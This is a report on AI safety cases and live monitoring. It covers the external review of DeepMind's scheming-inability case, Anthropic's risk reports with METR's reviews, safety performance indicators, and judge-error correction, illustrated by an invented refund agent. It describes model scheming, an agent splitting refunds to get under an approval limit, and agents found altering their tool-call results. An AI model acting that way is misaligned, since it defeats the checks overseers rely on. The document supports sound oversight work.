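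After the tests, the developers save a new version of the safety case. It names version 2.0 in its main claim, cites the new results, and gives a reason for each piece of old evidence they kept.

### A pattern for systems that keep changing

Lee and colleagues offer a reusable outline for this situation called the continuous-evolution pattern. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. Four things support this claim: a formal change-control procedure, a comparison with the earlier version, live indicators that stay within bounds the developers declared beforehand, and a record of who checked and approved the new safety case. All the evidence should carry a date and a link to earlier versions.

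For version 2.0 of the invented agent, the change-control evidence would include proof that the shop can restore version 1.1. The comparison would use the 400 test cases, preferably with a non-inferiority margin. An indicator might be the share of the agent's refunds that staff later find wrong. The approval record would name the person who accepted the new result on excluded requests.

Showing that version 2.0 is no worse than version 1.1 doesn't help much if the shop was wrong to think version 1.1 safe. Lee and colleagues found this weakness when they reviewed 112 studies, collected in August 2025. Authors often claimed that a system was "no worse" than another without establishing how safe the other one was or how large a loss they would accept. Many also failed to state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was. At most about 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring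 and decisions after release.

In principle, the pattern addresses all three gaps, but Lee and colleagues have not reported a trial of it. Their worked example, the tender-evaluation case, follows a different pattern. The comparison could also mislead. In one of their illustrations, a new language model matches or exceeds the safety scores of two predecessors that people have used safely for over a year, and the developer infers that the new model is safe too. But the old tests cover what the old models did, so they may well miss something only the new model can do, such as splitting a refund. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of inference cannot guarantee future behaviour.

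The proposed builder, software for keeping a safety case up to date, would also turn a risk assessment into the first outline of claims. A government body or accredited third party would use a validator to check that the safety case is complete and consistent, that its evidence is authentic, and that it meets standards such as ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI systems. The shared registry would store the versions that pass.

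A builder could automatically replace the invented shop's old trial results with new ones, but this could also make a faulty argument look up to date. Software that checks whether every claim has evidence would not flag the claim about large refunds, so people still need to look for ways the argument could be wrong.

### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

Six reviewers did this for a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running, to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests indicated that the model did not have both.

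*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the review, in which six people each worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the safety case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then examined its scope, logic and evidence. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the conclusion is wrong.

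The reviewers found the argument clearly presented and the tests thoughtful, and commended DeepMind for making the tests public. Arguing that the model lacks an ability also avoids the harder problem of proving that its aims are good. The reviewers considered the argument more open about its structure and some of its weak points than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

The reviewers' most relevant criticism for a versioned record is that DeepMind did not define the system. They could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone, the model with its tools and memory, or the whole arrangement, including the people who oversee it. DeepMind also did not explain what happens when the model is updated. The reviewers wrote their own description of the system, with 11 components, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only the language model. Memory and tools could make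 up for abilities the model lacks, for instance by giving it information about its surroundings. The refund agent's safety case would have the same defect if it named the model and left out the refund tool.

DeepMind limited its safety case to "immediate successors" of the model within four months. The reviewers considered this limit too informal because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. They recommend stating which events require a new evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in measured ability, wider deployment or new information about threats. Situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so DeepMind's own product work could improve these abilities and invalidate the safety case before the four months were over. The invented shop could write that its safety case lapses after six months, or earlier if the model, the tools, the refund limit or the language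 of the conversations changes.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. Nobody had to hide anything when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, or when a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The reviewers found that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in actual use.

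DeepMind had clarified what it meant by the main claim before the project began, and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, though they said they did not know whether DeepMind had used it for one. If DeepMind meant it as research, the missing operational detail is a smaller fault.

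The review is better evidence for having outsiders read a safety case than for Assurance 2.0, the method the reviewers used. Bloomfield helped create that method, and the reviewers report that many of their later findings were already apparent on their first reading.

### Anthropic's risk reports as successive versions

Four months is a short time for a safety case to remain in use, but AI developers release models so often that a longer period may be unrealistic. Anthropic has dealt with this by committing to publish a new risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about sabotage by AI as numbered claims, much like a safety case. The research organisation METR has reviewed several of these documents.

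The series began with Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, based largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises the pilot report's conclusion that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Anthropic extended this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. This scope works like a context in GSN, since a model outside it needs a new argument.

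METR's review of the February 2026 edition shows how a claim can be right while the argument for it is weak. Anthropic had claimed very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests that they could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

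METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers would be compatible with a risk of 1% or 49%. Five employees first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also noted that an AI doing all the research work under human direction could speed up progress dangerously without fully automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation, but it considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

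METR published two versions of this review. METR recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it and includes the objection about the miscounted answer (METR, 2026). The updated version covers the text METR expected after corrections, and an appendix lists what changed. METR also separately reviewed the 11 February and 3 March drafts of an earlier report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see which objection led to which correction. METR was not fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the February review, but it did not redact anything.

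The August 2026 edition covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic used it to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and to disclose a lapse in its protection against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, Anthropic retroactively revised one of its earlier ratings as a result.

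Change tracing would not have found this problem, because nothing had changed. The system had not matched its description for eleven months. To catch such a mismatch, the invented shop could regularly check that the refund tool in live use is the one named in its safety case. Keeping past reports also helps, because a reader can go back to the February edition and check which of its claims depended on the filters being on.

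External review of these reports is not routine. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an external review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August edition.

### Whether safety cases improve judgement

Supporters of safety cases value them because they make reasoning explicit, and the review of DeepMind's safety case supports this. DeepMind had written down its premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so the reviewers could challenge it. If DeepMind had published only test scores, the reviewers would have had to guess how it got from the scores to its conclusion.

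Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that writing a safety case could nevertheless make researchers' judgement worse, because they are looking for reasons why a model is safe. The pressure to find such reasons is greater if the company would probably go ahead even without a good case. He would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents and interviews with employees, with comments from outside experts.

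Greenblatt also presents the main argument against his view, which is that the developer should carry the burden of proof and that evidence about powerful AI is likely to be sparse. On this argument, a developer that cannot make a required safety case should stop, whereas one that only has to report evidence of danger may find little and conclude that it can continue. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but expects that developers would in practice write poor safety cases and release the model anyway. He suggests putting a safety case inside the risk report, where others can criticise it. One reader replied that changing the document's title would probably not make employees more willing to write about extreme dangers.

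Established industries have had the problem Greenblatt fears. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed obvious risks. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of such documents, including excessive length, obscure language, too little involvement by the people who operated the aircraft, and assuming from the start that it was safe. He called the result "paper safety". His inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

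Some critics object to attaching a number to confidence in the whole argument. The invented shop can calculate an upper bound of 3.9% from its 120 trials, but it has no comparable way to calculate the probability that it has thought of every kind of wrongful payment. Barrett and colleagues had this problem when they tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence by estimating how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They decided not to publish figures because the estimates were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who did the exercise found that it made them think more carefully but that its outputs were not directly useful. A verbal rating such as "weak support" is less precise but probably more honest.

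Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering at the University of York, think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following much of the practice behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers tend to write theirs shortly before release, to argue that a finished model has passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash during testing, rather than because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design.

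They recommend starting from hazards, or potential sources of harm. Developers should first try to remove a hazard, then reduce the likelihood or severity of the harm, and finally record the risk that remains and who has accepted it. They track all this in a hazard log. In British practice, the person responsible keeps reducing the risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Feakins and colleagues illustrate the approach with a GSN tree for two hazards of advanced AI, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, each with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

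In their view, this also answers Greenblatt, because a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk. That answer is only partly convincing, because the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with decades of experience in the method, and a hazard log doesn't stop a company from wanting a favourable conclusion. But a log gives people a place to record dangers before they have an argument to defend.

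In the invented shop, a developer could have entered "agent splits a large refund into smaller payments" in the log while designing the refund tool. The best response would have been to make the tool add up all payments on an order and require staff approval once the total passes $100. Code would then have enforced the claim about large refunds, and the shop could have replaced the model without reopening that claim.

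## Tying live measurements to the claims of a safety case

Most of the evidence in the refund agent's safety case comes from tests the invented shop ran before release. To find out whether the claims still hold once customers use the agent, the shop has to attach live measurements to those claims and decide beforehand which values would count against them. Engineers of self-driving vehicles, who have worked on this problem for longer than developers of language models, call such a measurement a safety performance indicator (SPI).

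### Metric, threshold and claim

The link between safety performance indicators (SPIs) and safety cases comes from UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. An earlier edition described SPIs only as performance metrics related to safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) found this so general that people applied the term to almost anything. Under their stricter definition, an SPI is a metric that is measured, has a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case.

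A camera's rate of missed pedestrians, say 1%, is only a metric. Engineers can turn it into an SPI once they have worked out how many misses the vehicle's other sensors can make up for. Koopman and Kane call all other metrics, such as how smoothly the vehicle takes corners, key performance indicators (KPIs). Customer satisfaction is a KPI for the invented shop. It is a poor guide to safety because customers are usually pleased to get a refund even when they aren't owed one.

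The logic runs in one direction only:

claim true → no breach

breach → claim false

A safety claim can be false even if live measurements never show a breach. If the shop claims that its agent never refunds more than an item's price, one overpayment refutes the claim, but a year without a recorded overpayment doesn't prove it. The request that would trigger one may not have arrived yet, or the metric may miss some overpayments, such as those the agent makes in store vouchers.

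A claim about a rate needs more care, because it can still be true after a few failures. Koopman and Kane describe a fleet whose safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. When a vehicle has such an incident, engineers have to look at the whole fleet's history to judge whether it was the one they had allowed for or part of a trend. A breach based on a sample is therefore strong evidence against the claim but seldom strictly refutes it. The example also shows how SPIs differ from safety monitors, which act at once on a single vehicle, for instance by stopping it. In the shop, the refund tool acts as a monitor when it rejects a payment of $101, while the monthly number of rejections can serve as an SPI.

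Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators measure something that tends to go wrong earlier, such as a backup system that switches on unexpectedly often. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. A panel that examined safety at the oil company BP had earlier criticised the company for relying on lagging figures, such as injuries that kept people off work. But Hopkins (2009) argues in *Thinking about process safety* that the injury figure was flawed because it measured the wrong danger, not because it was lagging. Most such injuries are slips and falls, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, and a leading indicator of the wrong danger would also be of little use.

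Developers have to choose the thresholds themselves. UL sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk.

### Indicators for the refund agent

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive measurements from the safety case rather than from whatever data engineers happen to have. For each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, they ask what could happen in operation that would undermine it. For each answer, they specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what value triggers a review.

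For a vehicle that detects pedestrians, an indicator could be triggered when the rate of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles is more than 10% above the rate in testing, when a camera has not been calibrated for six months, or when the vehicle is running an unapproved version of the software. Indicators can therefore include maintenance records as well as performance scores, if the safety case depends on the maintenance.

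The invented shop could use the same method to write these indicators for version 1.1 of its agent:

| Claim (invented example) | Metric | Breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handle every refund over $100 | Orders on which the agent paid more than $100 in total without staff approval | Any | Staff take over all refunds the same day |
| No refund exceeds the item's price | Items refunded for more than their price | Any | Staff take over all refunds the same day |
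| The agent pays on fewer than 5 in 100 excluded requests | Payments in a monthly sample of 200 excluded requests | 5 or more | Staff approve each refund until developers find the cause |
| The agent pays at least 8 in 10 refunds due | Payments in a monthly sample of 200 requests where a refund was due | Fewer than 170 | Staff review recent refusals and pay what the shop owes |
| Staff handle every refund over $100 (leading) | Payments that the refund tool rejects as too large, per 1,000 conversations | More than 5 | Developers read the conversations within a week |
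| The safety case describes the agent in use | Model snapshot, prompt and refund tool | Any difference | Restore the listed version or rerun the full suite |

The threshold is five payments in 200 because the shop's offline standard requires a 95% upper bound below 5%. Four payments give an upper bound of about 4.5%, and five give about 5.2%. If the agent still fails as rarely as it did in testing (1 request in 120), the shop will get a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the sample will reach the threshold about 97% of the time.

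Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's margin of 10% above the test rate would not work here. Two payments in 200 would exceed it, which would happen in about half of all months even if nothing had changed. A narrow margin suits a fleet that covers many miles, but the shop has to pay people to find each of its 200 cases. If the policy excludes a quarter of refund requests, they have to read about 800 conversations and check the orders behind them.

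After a breach, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy say engineers should assess which parts of the safety case it affects. The engineers then either record why the claim still stands or take action, ranging from lowering a speed limit to grounding the fleet. They may also find that they set the trigger badly. If the argument itself has to change, the organization saves a new version of it, as it would after changing the model.

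Larger safety cases contain too many claims for each to have an indicator. In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) choose which claims to monitor in four steps. Experts first rate how far they accept each of the lowest-level claims and how much information they have about it. The researchers convert these ratings into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and combine them up to the main claim. They then look for specific doubts about any claim whose uncertainty exceeds a limit, 0.2 in their example. They can settle some doubts with more tests or analysis, and they define SPIs for those that only data from the road can settle.

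This is a sensible way to direct effort, but the combined numbers mean little. In the example of a vehicle that drives through construction zones, belief in the main claim was 0.017, mostly because the method multiplies the beliefs in all the claims beneath it. Almost any safety case with enough claims would get a very low score this way.

### From monitored assumptions to updated risk

The idea of using a safety case as a list of things to monitor is older than UL 4600. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed writing the argument in a form that a computer can check:

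A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

This means that system S provably meets requirement R as long as assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true. Once engineers have written the assumptions down, software can check some of them while the system runs. In the refund agent's safety case, S would be the refund tool with its $100 limit, and R would be the claim that staff handle every larger refund. Writing the proof would have exposed the missing assumption that each refund is a single payment. The first indicator in the table can detect a larger refund split into several payments because it adds up all payments on an order.

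Rushby expected monitoring to miss some problems. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth lurched because its software had restarted on the assumption that at most one of its accelerometers was faulty, when two were. A monitor could not simply have checked that assumption, because detecting faulty sensors was the hard part. He also suggested recording how software behaves during testing and flagging any different behavior in operation, though a difference might only mean that the software had met a situation nobody had tested.

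A false assumption does not always mean that failure is near, and a hasty response can do harm. In 1997 the displays of an Airbus A300 went blank while its pilots were trying to recover from an upset, because the software flagged the aircraft's real roll rate as implausible and reset itself. The shop faces a mild version of this problem, because customers will wait longer for money they are owed if staff take over all refunds after every minor breach.

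Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" in 2015 for a safety case that engineers keep connected to operational data. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses a gap in most such schemes. A breach shows engineers which claim is in doubt, but not how much more dangerous the system has become, which they also need to know. Denney and Pai are particularly concerned with practical drift, in which operators relax one precaution after another to improve performance, and nobody notices the rising risk because no accident has happened yet.

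Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway's centreline. If the markings are obscured, the aircraft is supposed to disengage the network. Suppose this precaution worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. For s successes in t tests and y successes in n live operations, the updated estimate is

(s + y) / (t + n)

The operators then let the aircraft deviate for longer before it disengages the network, and the precaution fails in 4 of 10 live operations. The estimate falls to 30/42, or 71%. Denney and Pai enter this figure in a model of how failures combine, along with a higher estimate of how often markings are obscured. The probability of running off the side of the runway rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations. Dividing the new risk by the baseline gives what they call the risk ratio, here 1.49. The risk is still "low"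 on aviation's coarse scale. When the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability reaches about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the baseline and above the approved limit. The calculated risk can exceed the limit in this way even if no aircraft has left the runway.

Denney and Pai's numbers are illustrative, but their limit of two failures in ten operations shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. A precaution that works exactly as well as it did in testing would breach that limit 47% of the time.

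The risk ratio could still help the invented shop. In testing, the agent paid on 1 of 120 excluded requests. If it pays on 5 of the next 200 in live use, the combined estimate is 6/320, or 1.9%, which is far below the 5% in the claim but 2.25 times the baseline. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble live requests, which Denney and Pai expect the safety case to establish. If the tests were easier, the old results would make the estimate too low, and the live figure of 2.5% would be more accurate.

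In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) use the estimated risk to determine how operators should respond. If the risk has risen but is still below the target, operators can improve the weak precaution or accept the risk. If it exceeds the target, they generally have to stop operating and redesign.

### Indicators that check the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues noticed that people who use SPIs rarely explain why the indicators should keep a safety case valid. They wrote out that argument as a GSN tree with three parts.

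Engineers first define the indicators. They need enough lagging indicators to register every loss and near miss, enough leading ones to leave time to react, and indicators on all the important branches of the safety case. They also have to update the indicators whenever the system changes. Second, they collect breaches reliably and promptly look for the cause of each. Third, they respond by revising the safety case and its indicators, restricting the system's use or repairing the system.

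Ratiu and colleagues then raise 11 challenges to their own argument. The most fundamental is that a complex system in an open world may fail in ways that no set of indicators can detect. Even a well-chosen indicator misses some violations of its claim, and nobody can guarantee that the leading indicators will predict losses. The response may also come too late. If the refund agent began to pay excluded requests the day after a monthly sample, the shop could lose money for weeks before the next sample.

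Their remedy is a second layer of indicators, meta-SPIs, which track signs that the first layer is failing. The most important one records any loss that occurs without warning from a lower-level indicator. The duplicate refund behind EX-061 would have counted, because the shop's accountants discovered it without any earlier warning. A similar one records a breach high in the safety case with none below it. Either event suggests that the lower branches need more indicators.

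Other meta-SPIs measure how well people deal with breaches. If the same indicator breaches again before anyone has finished analysing the last breach, the team can't keep up and has to restrict the system at once. If a team repeatedly fails to find a cause, it needs better diagnostic records. Further breaches after a repair mean the repair did not work, and further breaches after a restriction call for a tighter one. In the invented shop, if there were five or more wrongful payments in a second month, after the developers thought they had fixed the prompt, that would be a reason to stop the agent from handling refunds.

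Ratiu and colleagues describe the eight meta-SPIs as a starting point and have not tried them on a real fleet. The main one only partly answers the challenge about unforeseen failures, because a loss must occur and someone must notice it before the meta-SPI can prevent another of the same kind. A team that already investigates its losses can adopt it with little extra work, by also asking which indicator should have given a warning.

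### Turning live data into a degree of confidence

An ordinary SPI has two states, so a year of clean operation leaves the safety case exactly as it was. Some researchers want confidence in a claim to rise slowly with good results and fall with bad ones. A group at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich uses subjective logic, which separates evidence against a claim from lack of evidence. For r successes and s failures,

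belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The three add up to 1. Without prior knowledge, the estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, which equals (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applied this to software that detects traffic cones, which had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing. In a driving simulator, Herd and Heinemann examined ten video frames at a time and counted a breach for each frame in which the software missed at least half of the nearby cones. Frames without a breach gradually add evidence for the claim, while a breach immediately moves some belief to disbelief. In one simulated drive, the software missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly.

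Ordinary Bayesian updating would add the new counts to the old ones, so a mostly clean set of frames could raise confidence despite a breach. Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from this method to get a faster warning. The resulting belief is more useful as an alarm level because it is no longer a probability. A belief of 0.9 after several penalties does not mean a 90% chance that the claim is true.

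A single confidence figure can also hide a weakness that appears only in some conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides a system's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate for each. It combines these estimates into an overall figure, weighted by how often each situation occurs. When the software cannot identify the situation with certainty, it divides the evidence by probability. If it assigns an 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's count and 0.2 to the second's.

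In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles and stayed uncertain where data were scarce. The researchers then tested a program that detects people in driving photographs:

| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
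| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The overall rate described clear days well but fog at dawn or dusk very poorly. The combined estimate from CUBICS was also 65.3%, but its uncertainty was about 21 times that of the simple pooled figure. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the factor was between 15 and 25. The two rates agree because the weights came from the same photographs, and they would differ if live driving involved more fog than the photographs did.

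The foggy result is probably evidence of a lower rate in fog, though Herd and colleagues treat it mainly as a gap in the data. Even with only 22 people, a 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%, entirely below the overall rate. The interval could be wide enough to include the overall rate if most of the 22 appeared in the same few photographs.

The method has several weaknesses, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Each condition that engineers add multiplies the number of situations, so many situations have hardly any data. Old results count as much as new ones, so the estimate can remain high after performance has declined. Mislabelled situations make performance in difficult conditions look better than it is. The photographs came from a stored, labelled collection, so CUBICS has not yet been shown to work on data from vehicles in use.

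The invented shop could easily borrow the basic idea. Suppose the agent pays on 5 of 200 sampled excluded requests. Of the 200, 185 were late returns, and the agent paid on one of them. The other 15 were for items the customer had damaged, and the agent paid on four. The formula above gives an estimated failure rate of about 1% for late returns and 29% for damaged items. The developers would know to investigate how the agent handles damaged items, and the shop could send those requests to staff without restricting the agent on the rest.

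### What carries over to language-model agents

The structure of metric, threshold, claim and response carries over to agents with little change, as do the meta-SPIs. Some indicators may work better for an agent than for a vehicle. Every payment by the refund agent passes through one tool, so the shop can compare each payment with the price of the item and the $100 limit. A vehicle has no such record of the pedestrians it failed to detect. Herd and Heinemann could count missed cones only because the simulator recorded where the cones were.

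The record has to come from the tool, not the agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) cites METR's investigation of an attack that AI agents carried out on the Hugging Face platform. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

Violations are much harder to observe when they depend on what an agent wrote or what a customer meant. Hua and colleagues propose that companies deposit money to back promises about their agents and pay users who can prove a breach from the logs. This requires rules that code can check, such as a list of permitted recipients, rather than "Never send money to people I don't like". Across three sets of agent tasks, their checks found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. They missed many violations because a deciding fact, such as the user's permission,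 appeared only in ordinary sentences. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record such facts as structured data, detection rose to 79.8%.

False alarms also rose, from 6.7% to 7.4%, and even a low rate matters when violations are rare. If 1 in 100 of the invented shop's conversations contained a violation and the same rates applied, 10,000 conversations would produce about 80 correct alarms and 730 false ones. A threshold of "any" would then be useless. The shop could instead have a person read each conversation that triggers an alarm and base the SPI on that person's verdict, which would also limit the effect of errors by automated judges.

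Even a careful reader of the whole conversation would miss some violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an assistant that shares a folder of introductory documents with a new engineer, as its user asked. One harmless-looking file contains pay guidance that only personnel staff and managers may see. Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases of this kind and 60 similar but permissible ones. Five models broke the rules in 90% to 98% of the first group. A check of the visible content alone judged 68.8% of the runs correctly, against 93.0% for a check with access to the organisation's records. The cases were designed so that the visible content would not reveal the violation, so the difference will be smaller in ordinary use. But EX-061 was a failure of this type, since only the payments database showed the earlier refund.

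More records don't solve every case. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out that rules apply to an agent's actions and not to what it knew, and that an agent can pass every check while using selected true facts to mislead. The refund agent might correctly state the 30-day limit for returns but leave out the exception that entitles the customer to a refund. The payments database would show nothing unusual, so someone who knows the policy would have to read the conversation to find the error. This is why the claim about refunds due depends on a sample.

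A team can also measure signals inside the model, but *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that this requires access to the model and that the signals are fallible estimates. The invented shop uses a hosted model and has no such access. The survey also warns that rules simplified enough for a computer to check can lose part of the policy's meaning. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes narrower, scheduled checks for operational failures, such as a lost permission or an outdated document. These checks are not meant to prove that an agent's open-ended answers are correct.

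CUBICS is harder to transfer to the shop than simple counts are, because weather and light fall into a few categories that people can agree on, while customers can ask for anything. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which agents built on language models lack. The shop could have a model sort requests into types, but its mistakes would make the estimates less accurate, just as mislabelled weather did. The shop would also have to restart the estimates whenever the provider changed the model.

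There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works for language-model agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how researchers validate agents, found that most papers on monitoring describe local safeguards and do not connect the live evidence to requirements, simulations and a safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) makes the connection in a simple way, by giving each monitor an identifier and writing it in the safety case diagram next to the claim it affects. The invented shop could add a column of monitor identifiers to its table of evidence. A developer who saw a breach in the logs could then find the claim, the offline result behind it and the person responsible for the response.

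## Comparing live behaviour with offline results

In testing, version 1.1 of the invented refund agent failed 32 of 400 test cases, or 8%. If a judge model then reads the agent's conversations with customers and reports that 9% are failures, the shop can't conclude that the agent does slightly worse in live use than in testing. Customers may send a different mix of requests from those in the suite. The test cases also had known right answers, but nobody has worked out the right answer to most live requests, so the 9% depends on a judge that makes mistakes. And if someone checks the figure every morning, it will eventually look bad by chance.

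### Correcting for the mix of requests

The invented suite contains 300 routine cases, of which the agent failed 12 (4%), and 100 disputed cases, in which the customer and the shop disagree about what happened. It failed 20 of those (20%). The shop wrote many disputed cases because they are hard, so they make up a larger share of the suite than of ordinary traffic. To predict the live failure rate, the shop weights each type's failure rate by its share of live requests:

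expected live rate = (routine share × 4%) + (disputed share × 20%)

If 90% of live requests are routine, the expected failure rate is 3.6% + 2.0% = 5.6%. If only 60% are routine, as might happen after Christmas when people return gifts without receipts, it is 2.4% + 8.0% = 10.4%. The failure rate nearly doubles even though the agent has not changed. A shop that compared these figures with the suite's 8% would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved in November and got worse in January.

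These predictions are fairly rough. Their 95% intervals are about 3.5% to 7.7% for the first mix and 7.0% to 13.8% for the second, which depends more on the 100 disputed cases.

Reweighting assumes that live requests of each type are as hard as the test cases of that type, which may be too optimistic if simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones. It also assumes that the shop can sort live requests into the right types and that the suite includes every type. When the shop compared its suite with 500 real requests, 20 of them (4%) matched nothing in the suite. Reweighting can't estimate how well the agent handles those. With the November mix for the other 96%, the overall failure rate could be from 5.4%, if the agent handles all the unmatched requests correctly, to 9.4%, if it fails them all. The shop can narrow that range only by grading some of the unmatched requests.

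*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and predictions changes. Reweighting can correct for a simple kind of data drift, but not for concept drift. If the shop shortened its returns period from 30 days to 14, the same request would have a different right answer, and the old test results would no longer apply.

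Correct answers are often unavailable in live use, so many teams monitor drift as a proxy for performance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that many shifts are harmless and proposes testing whether the error rate has risen. That test suits the refund agent better, since the agent probably handles lamps as well as kettles, but it requires some live conversations with reliable grades.

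### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Such a judge would score an agent that is right 95% of the time too low, at 87%, and an agent that is right half the time too high, at 60%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's estimate with a small random sample that people also grade. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several versions of it, which fit one formula:

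estimate = H + λ × (J_all − J_sample)

H is the failure rate that people found in the sample, J_sample is the judge's rate on the same conversations, and J_all is the judge's rate on the much larger set that only the judge has graded. In the basic method, λ is 1.

In the invented shop, the judge flags 900 of 10,000 conversations (9.0%). People grade another 400, chosen at random, and find 24 failures (6.0%). The judge flags 38 of those 400 (9.5%), including 22 of the 24 real failures and 16 conversations that were fine. The corrected estimate is

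6.0% + (9.0% − 9.5%) = 5.5%

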